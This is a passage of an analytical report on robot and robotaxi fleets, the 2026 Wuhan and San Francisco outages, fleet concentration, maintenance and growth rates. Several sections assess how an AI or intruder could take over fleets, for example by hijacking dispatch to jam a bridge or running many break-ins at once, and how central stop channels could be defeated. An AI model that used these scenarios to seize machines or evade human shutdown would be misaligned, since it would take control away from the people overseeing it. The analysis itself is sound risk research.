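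Amazon needs forecasts because simulating a couple of thousand robots exactly would be too slow, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*. The planning software already uses all the computing time available.

Amazon says DeepFleet will improve the robots' travel time by 10%, but it has not published a method for that figure. The paper doesn't test the claim, since it measures only how well the models predict. Amazon Science is also inconsistent about what DeepFleet does. It first says the model can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but later describes forecasting congestion as the initial use and assigning robots to tasks as a longer-term goal.

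In the paper, DeepFleet makes forecasts but doesn't assign tasks, control the robotic arms, choose which orders to fill or tell workers where to stand. If the planner relied on its forecasts, someone who falsified them might cause detours and jams. But the model's predictions take the same form as a robot's commands (forward, turn, load, unload, wait), so Amazon could probably build a later version that drives the robots directly.

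The coordinator in the paper also manages a single floor. An intruder who took over one site's coordinator would control, on average, about 3,300 of Amazon's million robots. To command the rest, the intruder would have to repeat the attack at more than 300 sites or break into whatever system Amazon uses to send software to all of them.

### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had its largest fleet in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, its cars there began to stop in the road, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, Reuters (2026) reports, while 数智研究社 (2026), a Chinese technology column, gives 80 to 100. Other drivers rear-ended some of the cars, but police reported no injuries. Passengers on overpasses and elevated roads waited up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

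Baidu's support staff evidently could not cope with a hundred breakdowns at once. In one passenger's account, repeated by the Chinese news site FintecDaily (2026), the car turned a corner and stopped, and its screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The door still opened, so the passenger got out and walked away. Another passenger's emergency calls kept cutting off, and it took more than 20 calls to the ordinary customer line to reach anyone, according to Phoenix Technology (2026).

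Police blamed a "system failure". According to the column by 数智研究社, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, and their software responded with a "minimum-risk" stop. That explanation fits the agent's remark, but Baidu had still not published the cause by early September.

Wuhan had more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars in late 2024, so only about a tenth of the fleet stopped in traffic. More would probably have stopped there if every car had lost its connection. The rest may have been parked or have pulled out of traffic, or the fault may have affected only some of the servers.

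The day after the fault, Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan, and it later did the same in several other cities. Regulators stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars across mainland China, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that permits were in force again by late July. The cars returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, after about four months, but avoided the busy centre. On August 18 the service updated its terms, which now list network faults, hacking and power failures among the risks passengers accept.

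A new national standard deals with this kind of failure. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes the final draft from June, which allowed remote assistance but did not let a car's driving system depend on it to drive. If communications failed, the car had to respond reasonably by itself, such as by stopping safely. The government has since approved the standard, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Xinhua (2026). Xinhua's summary of the approved version doesn't mention remote assistance, so the final wording may differ.

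If the cloud explanation is right, the cars in Wuhan responded on their own by stopping where they were. The standard will prevent a repeat only if inspectors require cars to move out of traffic before they stop.

### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

Three months before the Wuhan stoppage, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across almost a third of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of junctions.

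Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog. Cars waited in the road for answers.

The surge in requests may not fully explain why cars stalled. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time in February 2026. If it had a similar number in December and each answer took a full minute, they could have handled about 4,200 requests an hour. Only some of the 7,000 crossings needed an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. That could have delayed requests or stopped answers from reaching the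 cars. Waymo's account doesn't mention the network outage or give the number of cars that stalled.

Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the assistants treat every car as independent. Dispatch programs in mines avoid the problem by reserving road for each truck, but a robotaxi company can't reserve a public street.

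Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less hesitation. Two days after Waymo published its account, it paused the San Francisco service again, this time because of a flood warning, according to a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot.

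### Stopping a fleet and steering it

A driverless fleet is easy to stop because engineers design each car to stop when it loses information it needs, which is usually the safest thing it can do alone. A failed server or a slow help desk can therefore be enough to stop the fleet. Stopping it this way doesn't require knowing the roads, writing a valid command or understanding the software.

Using a fleet for something new is much harder. The platform has to keep working, the machines have to be able to do the job, and the people who charge and repair them have to carry on as usual, perhaps for weeks. During the failures in Wuhan and San Francisco, the central systems were working worse than normal. An AI would need those systems to work well to use the cars for something new, so neither failure is evidence that it could.

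Waymo's response to the power cut is better evidence. Within a few days, the company gave its cars a common order to park, sent them to depots and started to change how they behave at junctions where the traffic lights are out. Whoever controls Waymo's systems can therefore direct and reprogram the fleet. But the cars already parked and drove to depots every day. Teaching them a new skill would take training data and tests as well as access to Waymo's systems.

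Some harmful uses require no new driving ability. An AI that controlled dispatch could send several hundred empty cars to the same bridge, using ordinary destinations. The cars would block the bridge even though each one drove correctly. The AI would be steering the fleet, but the result would be another stoppage, which the company could probably end within hours if its staff still had access.

In 2025 security researchers reported flaws in several robots made by Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers, that could let an intruder take full control of them. In 2022 CNN reported that thieves had taken farm machines from a John Deere dealer in occupied Ukraine to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked the machines remotely. The Unitree flaws are stronger evidence that an intruder could direct machines, because control of a robot's main computer allows more than switching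 it off. But taking over a few robots does not show that someone could run thousands of them.

### How many operators run half of each fleet

The number of organizations that together run half of a fleet is a simple measure of how concentrated control is. The table also gives the number of companies that together supply the software for half of the fleet, because a supplier may be able to reach machines with many owners. Most of the numbers are estimates based on the companies' fleet sizes.

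| Fleet | Machines | Who runs half of them | Who supplies the software for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse mobile robots | at least 1.3 million | Probably one company, Amazon | The same company |
| Robotaxis | 12,000–15,000 | Two companies | The same two |
| Driverless mining trucks | about 7,800 | Probably several dozen mines | Two companies, EACON and CiDi |
| Humanoids | about 54,000 shipped | Many customers; no count | Two makers, AgiBot and Unitree |
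| Crop-spraying drones | about 700,000 | Hundreds of thousands of operators | One maker, DJI |
| Cars that drive under supervision | 7–15 million | Millions of owners | Perhaps two to five carmakers |
| Factory robot arms | about 5 million | Many thousands of plants | Probably four to six makers |

Waymo and Pony AI together have 7,256 robotaxis, about half the estimated total at either end of the range. Half the stock of factory arms would fill 2,500 plants with 1,000 arms each, which few plants have, or 25,000 plants with a more ordinary 100 each.

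In most of these fleets, suppliers are much more concentrated than operators. But a supplier can command only the machines that have a live connection to it. Carmakers can send their cars an update overnight, while many factory robot arms have no link to their maker. An intruder at an arm maker's head office might therefore reach only new arms and those that receive remote service.

A fleet with few operators can still be hard to take over. Waymo can afford a large security team, while a small metalworking firm may have nobody who works on security full time, so an intruder might get into 20 such firms sooner than into Waymo. But the intruder would then control only a few dozen robot arms bolted to the floor, rather than thousands of cars that can drive across a city.

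Dispersal has protected factories partly because human intruders have limited time to break into each plant separately. It would be less of an obstacle to an AI that could run thousands of break-ins at once. Factory arms would still be the harder fleet to command as a whole, because each production cell needs its own program.

### Central control as a danger and as a brake

A fleet with one centre can fail everywhere at the same time. Human taxi drivers make more mistakes than Waymo's software, but they don't all make the same mistake at once. Wang suggests in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that such system-wide failures may be harder for robotaxi companies to deal with than isolated accidents. Axios raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the streets during an earthquake, flood or fire. Such a disaster is also likely to damage the power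 supply and mobile networks that the cars and their assistants use. A deliberate attack could be worse than either accident, because the attacker could choose when it happens and prevent the company from sending a fix.

The same centre lets people halt the machines quickly. Waymo cleared its cars off the streets during the power cut and took them out of service before the flood. After Wuhan, Chinese officials had only a few companies to deal with. Nobody could halt five million factory arms with one order, because each plant would have to stop its own, though most plants have an emergency stop on the wall and a worker near enough to press it.

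These benefits depend on the right people keeping control of the platform. If an intruder controlled the login system, the staff might lose the power to stop the fleet when they needed it. A separate stop channel, run by different people and able only to halt the machines, would help. Someone who misused it could cause another stoppage like the one in Wuhan, which would be disruptive, but they could not use it to drive the cars.

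Preventing stoppages also conflicts with keeping a simple way to cause one. If a car stops whenever it loses contact with its company, a network fault can block a road, but people can also halt a hijacked fleet by cutting the connection. China's new standard and Waymo's update should both make cars less dependent on remote help, which will probably make accidental stoppages rarer. But disconnection could also become a weaker defence, because a car that copes well alone might keep driving to wherever an intruder had sent it. People would then have to block the cars on the street or wait for their batteries to run down.

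## How much physical work machines can do without human hands

The world's factory robots work between 0.3 and 1.5 hours for every 100 hours that people spend on physical work. Adding the other software-controlled machines brings the middle estimate to a little over one hour. Nearly all of these machines need people to load, charge and repair them.

### An estimate in machine-hours

As an illustration in round numbers, if five million factory arms each work 6,000 hours a year (20 hours a day for 300 days), they supply 30 billion hours of work. One billion manual workers at 2,000 hours a year each supply 2 trillion hours, so the arms work 1.5% as many hours as the people.

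The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, counted 284 million workers in extreme poverty in 2025, or 7.9% of all workers, according to Drishti IAS's *Employment and Social Trends 2026 Report* (2026). That implies about 3.6 billion workers in total, so a figure of one billion is too low.

Estimates of how much of people's work is physical vary. *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey report by Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), puts it at 35% of working hours in the United States. An Anthropic study put it at 46%, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. In Japan, 58% of workers in 2024 were not managers, professionals, technicians or clerks, based on *Employment by occupation and sex* (2026), a table from the Japanese labour institute JILPT. That figure overstates manual work because it includes shop assistants. But poorer countries have many more farmers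 and builders, so the physical share of work worldwide could still be as high as 60%.

There seems to be no worldwide figure for the hours an average robot arm works. An arm that runs one long shift a day might work 3,000 hours a year, and one that rarely stops might work 7,000.

| | Round numbers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arms | 5 million | 4.6 million | 5 million | 5.4 million |
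| Hours per arm per year | 6,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Arm-hours | 30 billion | 14 billion | 25 billion | 38 billion |
| Full-time manual workers | 1 billion | 2.2 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Worker-hours, at 2,000 each | 2 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| Arm-hours as a share of worker-hours | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Other fleets add fewer hours than one might expect from their size. If 1.3 million warehouse robots work 5,000 hours a year each, they add 6.5 billion hours. Four million computer-controlled machine tools working 2,500 hours a year each would add 10 billion, most of them with a machinist nearby. Robotaxis, mining trucks, milking robots, humanoids and crop-spraying drones together probably add less than a billion. That brings the total to about 42 billion hours, or 1.2% of the middle estimate for people.

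Robots do a larger share of the work in manufacturing. The IFR counts a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 469 in Germany and 1,066 in South Korea. If each robot works 5,000 hours a year and each employee 2,000, robots work about 4 hours for every 100 human hours in the world's factories, and about 27 in South Korea's.

### Why an arm-hour is not a worker-hour

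A welding arm on a fixed path may make more welds in an hour than several people. But a human welder also fetches parts, notices bent panels and helps when another machine jams. According to 최, Anthropic's study estimated that robots able to do a welder's whole job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as the person.

Robots that decide their own movements typically take 3 to 10 times as long as a person to do a task, but can work 20 hours a day, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). Such a robot would do between two and seven hours of human work in a day.

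The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each robot added in the United States between 1990 and 2007 replaced about 3.3 workers. At that rate, five million robots would replace 16.5 million people, or 0.9% of the 1.8 billion who do physical work. This result agrees with the machine-hours estimate partly by luck, because the 3.3 figure also includes jobs lost elsewhere in the economy. Still, both methods suggest that existing robots do around 1% of the world's physical work.

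### How many tasks robots could do

Robots could do far more physical work than they do now. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), they can perform about three quarters of physical work in the United States, which is 34% of all working hours. The study covered about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. It included tasks that robots can do only in places built for them, such as assembly lines, and most of the tasks it counted as doable have limits of this kind.

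Yee and colleagues estimated in 2025 that robots could do tasks that fill 13% of US working hours, or a little over a third of physical work. They compared robots' abilities, including those shown only in a laboratory, with the skill each task requires. Much of the gap between their 13% and Anthropic's 34% probably comes from Anthropic's broader rule about settings, since robots did not improve that much in ten months.

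Cost reduces the share much further. Anthropic found that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The 0.3% covers only work that people still do, so it leaves out most of what factory arms already do. An AI with a strong enough reason to avoid human help might also pay much more than an ordinary employer would.

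*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) takes a third approach, ranking occupations by how closely they relate to 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground. A language model scored how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities, and the researchers weighted the scores by how much each job depends on those abilities. Pile-driver operators ranked highest and foreign-language lecturers lowest. The index assumes that robots have all 16 capabilities, so it shows where better robots could matter but does not measure the share of work that robots can do today.

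Rivière and Denain looked at individual tasks instead. They excluded robots that follow a script, and rated the best available machine for each of 14 tasks in February 2026:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In regular commercial use | Picking varied goods in a warehouse; inspecting under water |
| In limited commercial use | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Works in a laboratory | Sorting parcels on a belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
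| Works in a laboratory with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking a simple meal |

Robots had reached commercial use in four of the 14 tasks, and three of those four mainly involve moving around. Moving around requires less precision than handling objects: a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass.

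Some of these ratings may already be out of date. The robot-testing company Playground tracks control software on five benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best software completed 25% of tasks at least 80% of the time in August 2026, up from 17% a year earlier, and that the share reached 43% by November. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of all software designed specifically for robots. But robots are still slow, and most of the benchmark tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

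Faster progress in software could also make Anthropic's 40-year projection too long. The projection depends on the price of robots, and a robot that works three times as fast does three times as much work for the same price.

### Keeping the machines running

Factory robot arms are very reliable, and makers often quote tens of thousands of hours between failures. Those figures usually leave out the gripper or welding gun, the cables and the rest of the cell, where most stoppages start. Manuals typically call for new backup batteries every one to three years and fresh grease or oil in the joints after 10,000 to 20,000 working hours.

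Even if each machine is reliable, a stock of millions will have frequent failures. If a robot arm fails on average once in 50,000 working hours, 25 billion arm-hours a year would produce 500,000 failures, or almost 1,400 a day.

| | Routine care | Known failures | Technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arms | Yearly checks; grease or oil every few years | Perhaps one per 50,000 hours for the arm alone | Perhaps one for every 20 to 100 arms |
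| Warehouse robots | Mobile robots charge themselves; people clean sensors and replace wheels and batteries | No public rate for mobile robots; Amazon's stowing arm drops or damages an item about every six minutes | No public ratio |
| Humanoids | A charge or new battery every two to five hours | No public rate; the forearm failed most often in Figure's BMW trial | No public ratio; probably far more per robot than for arms |

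The ratio of maintenance workers to factory arms is a guess. The United States has around 15,000 electro-mechanical and mechatronics technicians, or one for every 26 industrial robots. But these technicians also look after other equipment, and general plant mechanics do much of the work on robots. Newer warehouses seem to need more maintenance staff than older ones. Amazon says its highly automated site in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more people in maintenance and engineering.

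Replacing a worn motor on a large arm shows why this work is hard to automate:

1. A technician reads the fault code and tests whether the motor, its cable or the gearbox has failed.
2. The technician cuts the power, locks the switch and supports the arm with a hoist, because the joint may drop when the motor and its brake come off.
3. The technician removes a cover, unplugs the cables, unbolts the motor and lifts it out.
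4. The new motor goes in with a new seal, and the technician replaces any lost grease.
5. The technician lines the joint up with a reference mark, so the controller can relearn its position.
6. The arm runs its program slowly while the technician corrects any points that have moved.

AI can already help diagnose a fault, order the part and do the paperwork, but a person still has to handle the hoist, bolts and cables. Collab365's *Electro mechanical and mechatronics technologists and technicians* classes eight tasks from the official US list for this job, including keeping service records, as ones that current AI tools can mostly do.

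Studies of robot abilities disagree about repair work. Sartor and colleagues rank installation and repair among the occupations most closely related to robot capabilities, because the work uses strength, dexterity and spatial skill. Anthropic found that current robots can do little of a general repair worker's job, even in highly controlled places. Both findings could be right, because future robots could be able to do repair work that those now on sale cannot.

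No robot seems to repair other robots as a commercial service. The closest examples replace a part designed for quick removal. UBTech's Walker S2 changes its own battery, and the Chinese carmaker Nio has thousands of stations where machines swap car batteries. Robots have also improved at some repair steps. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors with flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, according to Rivière and Denain. Those connectors are easy to reach and always the same, while a technician often has to find a damaged one behind a cover.

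The need for repairs would matter most to an AI that wanted to do without people, since one with money could hire technicians.

### Energy and parts

Factory arms use little electricity. If an arm and its controller draw 1.5 kilowatts on average, five million of them use about 38 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.1% of the world's electricity. But arms stop as soon as the power does, and they depend on people to run the power stations and repair the lines.

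A country that stopped exporting parts would hurt the makers of new machines much sooner than the owners of old ones.

| Part | Who makes most of them | If deliveries stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cells | China, with over three quarters; South Korea and Japan follow | Drones would lose capacity within months of heavy use, vehicles over several years |
| Rare-earth magnets | China, with over 90% | Existing motors would keep working, because magnets rarely wear out |
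| Precision gears | Japan leads in gears for factory arms; China is catching up | Arms would run for years, and humanoids probably for much less |
| Bearings | Japan, Germany, Sweden, China and the United States | Fast spindles and wheels would fail first |
| Chips | Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones; Europe, Japan and the United States make many motor-control chips | Machines would run until a controller failed and the spares were gone |

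Magnets are the clearest example of one country's control. A humanoid has about 30 motors (China Money Network, *China’s Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns*, 2026) and needs up to 4.5 kilograms of magnets (Mark, *Every humanoid robot needs up to 4.5 kilos of rare earth magnets*, 2026). Both sources draw on an article that promotes a rare-earth company, so the 4.5-kilogram figure may be too high. Even at that weight, the 54,000 humanoids shipped so far would contain only about 240 tonnes of magnets, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Robot makers are therefore minor customers in a market that carmakers and wind-turbine builders dominate.

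China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and magnets in April 2025. Within weeks, Elon Musk told investors that the resulting shortage was affecting production of Tesla's Optimus robot. In October, China extended the controls to products containing even traces of Chinese material (Baskaran, 2025, *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*). China later suspended some of the controls until January 2027, but its magnet exports to the United States have fallen by 21%, according to China Money Network.

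The controls delayed robots, but no public record seems to exist of a robot maker closing because of them. They disrupted the car industry more, and Ford shut its Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets. Tesla was still developing Optimus and making few of the robots, so a delay did it much less harm.

Robots themselves are now part of the dispute. In July 2026 China threatened to retaliate against a US ban on Chinese robot imports, possibly by withholding rare earths (Stan, *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*, 2026). On November 30 it announced that exports of certain legged and wheel-legged robots, and of their components and software, will require licences from December 29 (TechNode, *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology*, 2026).

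China's export licence rules for legged robots have weight limits that start at 65 to 80 kilograms, so they don't cover small humanoids such as Unitree's R1, according to Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026). The rules also cover integrated joints, which combine a motor, gears and electronics. A foreign maker that buys Chinese joints may therefore need China's permission to build new robots and repair old ones. Unitree's shares fell after the announcement, according to Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026). China may grant most of the licences, so the effect on supply is still unknown.

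### If people stopped servicing the machines today

Suppose that at noon today everyone who loads, charges, refuels, unblocks or repairs these machines stopped work, while electricity and communications stayed on. Nobody has tested this, so the last column of the table is inferred from battery lives, refuelling habits and how each fleet works.

| Fleet | Number | Main work | Help it needs from people | What stops it first, and when |
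|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arms | about 5 million | Handling, welding and assembly | Parts, tools, new programs, repairs | Missing parts or a jam: minutes to hours |
| Machine tools and 3D printers | Several million computer-controlled machine tools; about 16 million home printers | Making parts | Loading, clamping, worn cutters, finishing | The end of the loaded job: hours, or about a day with full racks |
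| Humanoids | about 54,000 shipped | Shows, research, simple carrying | Charging, remote control, frequent repairs | An empty battery: two to five hours. With automatic swaps, a fall or broken hand: days or weeks |
| Warehouse robots | at least 1.3 million | Carrying goods indoors | Stowing, picking, clearing dropped items | Nobody at the stations: minutes to hours |
| Robotaxis and driverless trucks | about 10,000 cars with nobody at the wheel; a few hundred trucks | Carrying people and freight | Charging or fuel, cleaning, remote advice; people also load the trucks | An empty battery or tank: one to two days |
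| Updatable cars | 338 million connected; 7–15 million drive under supervision | Carrying people | A driver, and charging or fuel | An empty battery or tank: hours of driving. A parked car stays usable for weeks or months |
| Mining and farm machines | about 7,800 mining trucks; 60,000–85,000 milking robots | Hauling rock; milking | Excavator operators, fuel, repairs | Trucks have nobody to load them: minutes. Milk tanks fill up: one to three days |
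| Civilian drones | 10–15 million in the US, China and Europe | Filming, inspection, spraying | Charging, refilling, launching | An empty battery: under an hour. In a dock, dirt or worn propellers: weeks or months |
| Military drones | 15–17 million made in Ukraine and Russia in 2026 | Attack and observation | Crews to arm, launch and usually fly them | Nobody to launch them: at once |

Without people, most fleets would stop within two days, usually for lack of material or energy and rarely because of worn parts. Other machines could in principle deliver much of that material and energy. A self-loading car-body plant or a robotaxi depot with automatic chargers would need no new science, but its owner would have to build it.

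If machines took over all the loading and charging, repairs would become the next limit. One arm might run for years without failing, but a production line has many arms. If each arm fails once in 50,000 hours, a line of 100 arms running day and night would have its first failure after an average of 500 hours, or about three weeks. A car-body plant with 1,000 arms would have one after about two days. Spare arms could take over some of the work, but a single failed arm at a critical point can block a line. The 30-day unattended runs at FANUC's robot factory are therefore impressive, and extending them to a year would be hard.

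The assumption that electricity stays on is generous. If the people who run power stations also stopped working, factory arms and chargers would probably lose power within days in many places, though solar panels and dams might keep some sites running longer. A long power cut could also drain the backup batteries that preserve the record of each arm's joint positions, and many arms would then need a technician to recalibrate them before they could restart.

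### Strikes, shutdowns and a helicopter on Mars

Strikes are the closest thing to a real test of how much factories can do without workers. When about 48,000 General Motors workers walked out in September 2019, the company's American factories stopped producing at once, even though they had thousands of robots. About two weeks later, its pickup plant in Silao, Mexico, where workers were not on strike, ran out of parts and stopped too. The strike does not show how long the robots could have run alone, because managers had no reason to keep welding bodies that nobody would finish. The Silao shutdown supports the view that missing material stops a factory long before its machines wear out.

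The port terminals at Norfolk, Virginia, have automated stacking cranes, but they too closed when dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024.

The three big Detroit carmakers closed their North American factories for about two months in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, then restarted them. The shutdown did not ruin the robots, though maintenance staff could still enter the buildings, which made it easier on the machines than complete abandonment. Most factory arms might therefore still work after an AI had lost its human helpers for a few weeks.

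A power failure can stop machines within seconds, as when a blackout across Spain and Portugal halted factories and trains on April 28, 2025. Engineers restored most of the supply by the next morning.

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter is the best example of a machine working without human hands. It made 72 flights on Mars, as Rivière and Denain note, and nobody could service it between flights. It charged itself from a solar panel and lasted almost three years, until it damaged its rotor blades on landing. But its engineers had designed it to work without repairs, it carried no cargo, and it flew for only a little over two hours in total.

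## How fast the machines multiply compared with computing power

The world's AI computing capacity now doubles about every nine months, while the number of factory robots doubles about every eight years. Humanoids, robotaxis and military drones are multiplying as fast as computing capacity, or nearly as fast, but there are still few humanoids and robotaxis, and most military drones fly only once. Two models of a fully automated economy suggest that machines that can build more machines could double in number about once a year. The first doubling would probably take several years.

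### Doubling times

A quantity that grows by a share g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number of factory robots grows by 9% a year, so it doubles in 0.693 / 0.086, or about 8 years. Some rows of the table show the number of machines in use, while others show yearly sales or output.

| What is growing | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robots in use | 9% in 2025 | 8 years |
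| Connected cars | 11.5% a year (forecast) | just over 6 years |
| Logistics robots, yearly sales | 21% in 2025 | just over 3½ years |
| DJI crop-spraying drones in use | 400,000 to 600,000 in a year | 20 months |
| Driverless mining trucks in China | nearly or fully doubled in a year | about 12 months |
| Ukrainian military drones, yearly output | 0.8 million in 2023 to about 10 million in 2026 | 10–11 months |
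| Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel | about 1,500 to 10,000 in 23 months | 8–9 months |
| Waymo's fleet since June 2026 | 3,871 to 4,488 | about 2 years |
| Waymo's fleet under its plan | 4,488 to 20,000 in 13 months | 6 months |
| Humanoids, half-yearly shipments | about fourfold in a year | 6 months |
| AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold in the latest year | 9 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold in the latest year | 5–6 months |

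The computing figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates capacity from chip sales. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. Growth has since slowed to the table's figure of 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

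By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is four H100s for every factory arm. If capacity has grown 2.6-fold again in 2026, there are now more than nine per arm.

Cognitive output is harder to measure than computing power because it has no agreed unit. The closest measure is probably the capacity to run trained models as agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). It grew faster than raw computing power because newer chips do this work more efficiently than their arithmetic speed would suggest. The measure includes how much work the chips could do but not improvements in the models, so useful output has probably grown even faster.

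Other measures are less suitable for this comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November 2026, against a previous record of 169, but these scores can't be converted into a number of workers. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. That pace would multiply it about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth can't continue for long. The figure also covers only one company.

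Computing power may not keep growing faster than the stock of machines. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. Yet spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs could keep quadrupling their computing power only if this spending eventually more than doubled every year, which would require AI to speed up the whole economy. Data centres need buildings, transformers and power stations, so their growth also depends on physical work.

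### Why growth from a small base misleads

Makers had shipped about 54,000 humanoids by the end of September 2026. Doubling that total would take about as many new machines as the robot arms that factories install every month, so the number of humanoids can grow by several hundred per cent with little change in the world's stock of machines.

The next table shows how long it would take for humanoids to become as numerous as factory arms. It starts at the end of 2026 with about 70,000 humanoids and 5.5 million arms, and assumes that no humanoid wears out. In the first three rows, the number of arms grows by 9% a year.

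| Assumption | Time until humanoids match factory arms |
|---|---|
| The total shipped quadruples every year | about 3½ years |
| The total shipped triples every year | just over 4 years |
| Yearly sales reach IDC's forecast of 750,000 in 2030, then keep growing at the same rate | about 7 years |
| Sales stay at the latest rate, 64,000 a year | never, because factories add about 400,000 arms a year, after retirements |

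The answer depends almost entirely on how long the current growth lasts. Wear matters less while growth is fast, because most of the machines are new. If the total number of humanoids tripled every year, nearly nine tenths of them would be under two years old. Humanoids are also still slow, so equal numbers would not mean equal output.

A 2025 Epoch AI study of the supply of humanoid parts found that makers could plausibly build 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, according to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The study also found that output of more mature kinds of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months. If humanoid sales doubled at that pace from about 54,000 in 2026, they would reach only 0.4 to 1.5 million in 2030. To reach 5 million by then, they would have to double every seven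 months.

### From AI-directed workers to self-copying machines

All these rates describe machines that people build. If robots built robots, production could speed up as their number grew. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes this process in three stages. They call the note rough and express limited confidence in its methods.

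In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and microphone while an AI gives advice on each task, and other AI systems reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- **Better workers, about 2 times.** The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
- **Better-run firms, about 3 times.** The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
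- **More manual workers, about 2 times.** People whose office jobs AI has taken over would move to physical work.

These gains are probably too large. If about half of the world's work is already physical, doubling the manual workforce would require almost every office worker, teacher and doctor to switch to manual work. A top firm may also owe its lead to its location, prices or equipment, which an AI adviser can't copy. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is much more cautious. It cites data showing that a plant in the top tenth of its industry gets at least 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and it assumes that AI could close only a third of that gap. A tenfold rise in output would also need far more steel, electricity and machinery, however well people worked.

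In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories build more robots and more factories. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double in about a year, and gives two calculations:

1. **The value of factories and their output.** US manufacturing adds about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment. If all that value became new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four.
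2. **The time a robot takes to pay for itself.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average speed, would do $240,000 of work. If it cost $100,000, it would earn back its price in five months. New factories would also cost money and take time to build, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, while cheap AI labour in design and management could bring it back to about one.

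Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the robot calculation, for which their main text gives a doubling time of about a year and an appendix gives "a few years". Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

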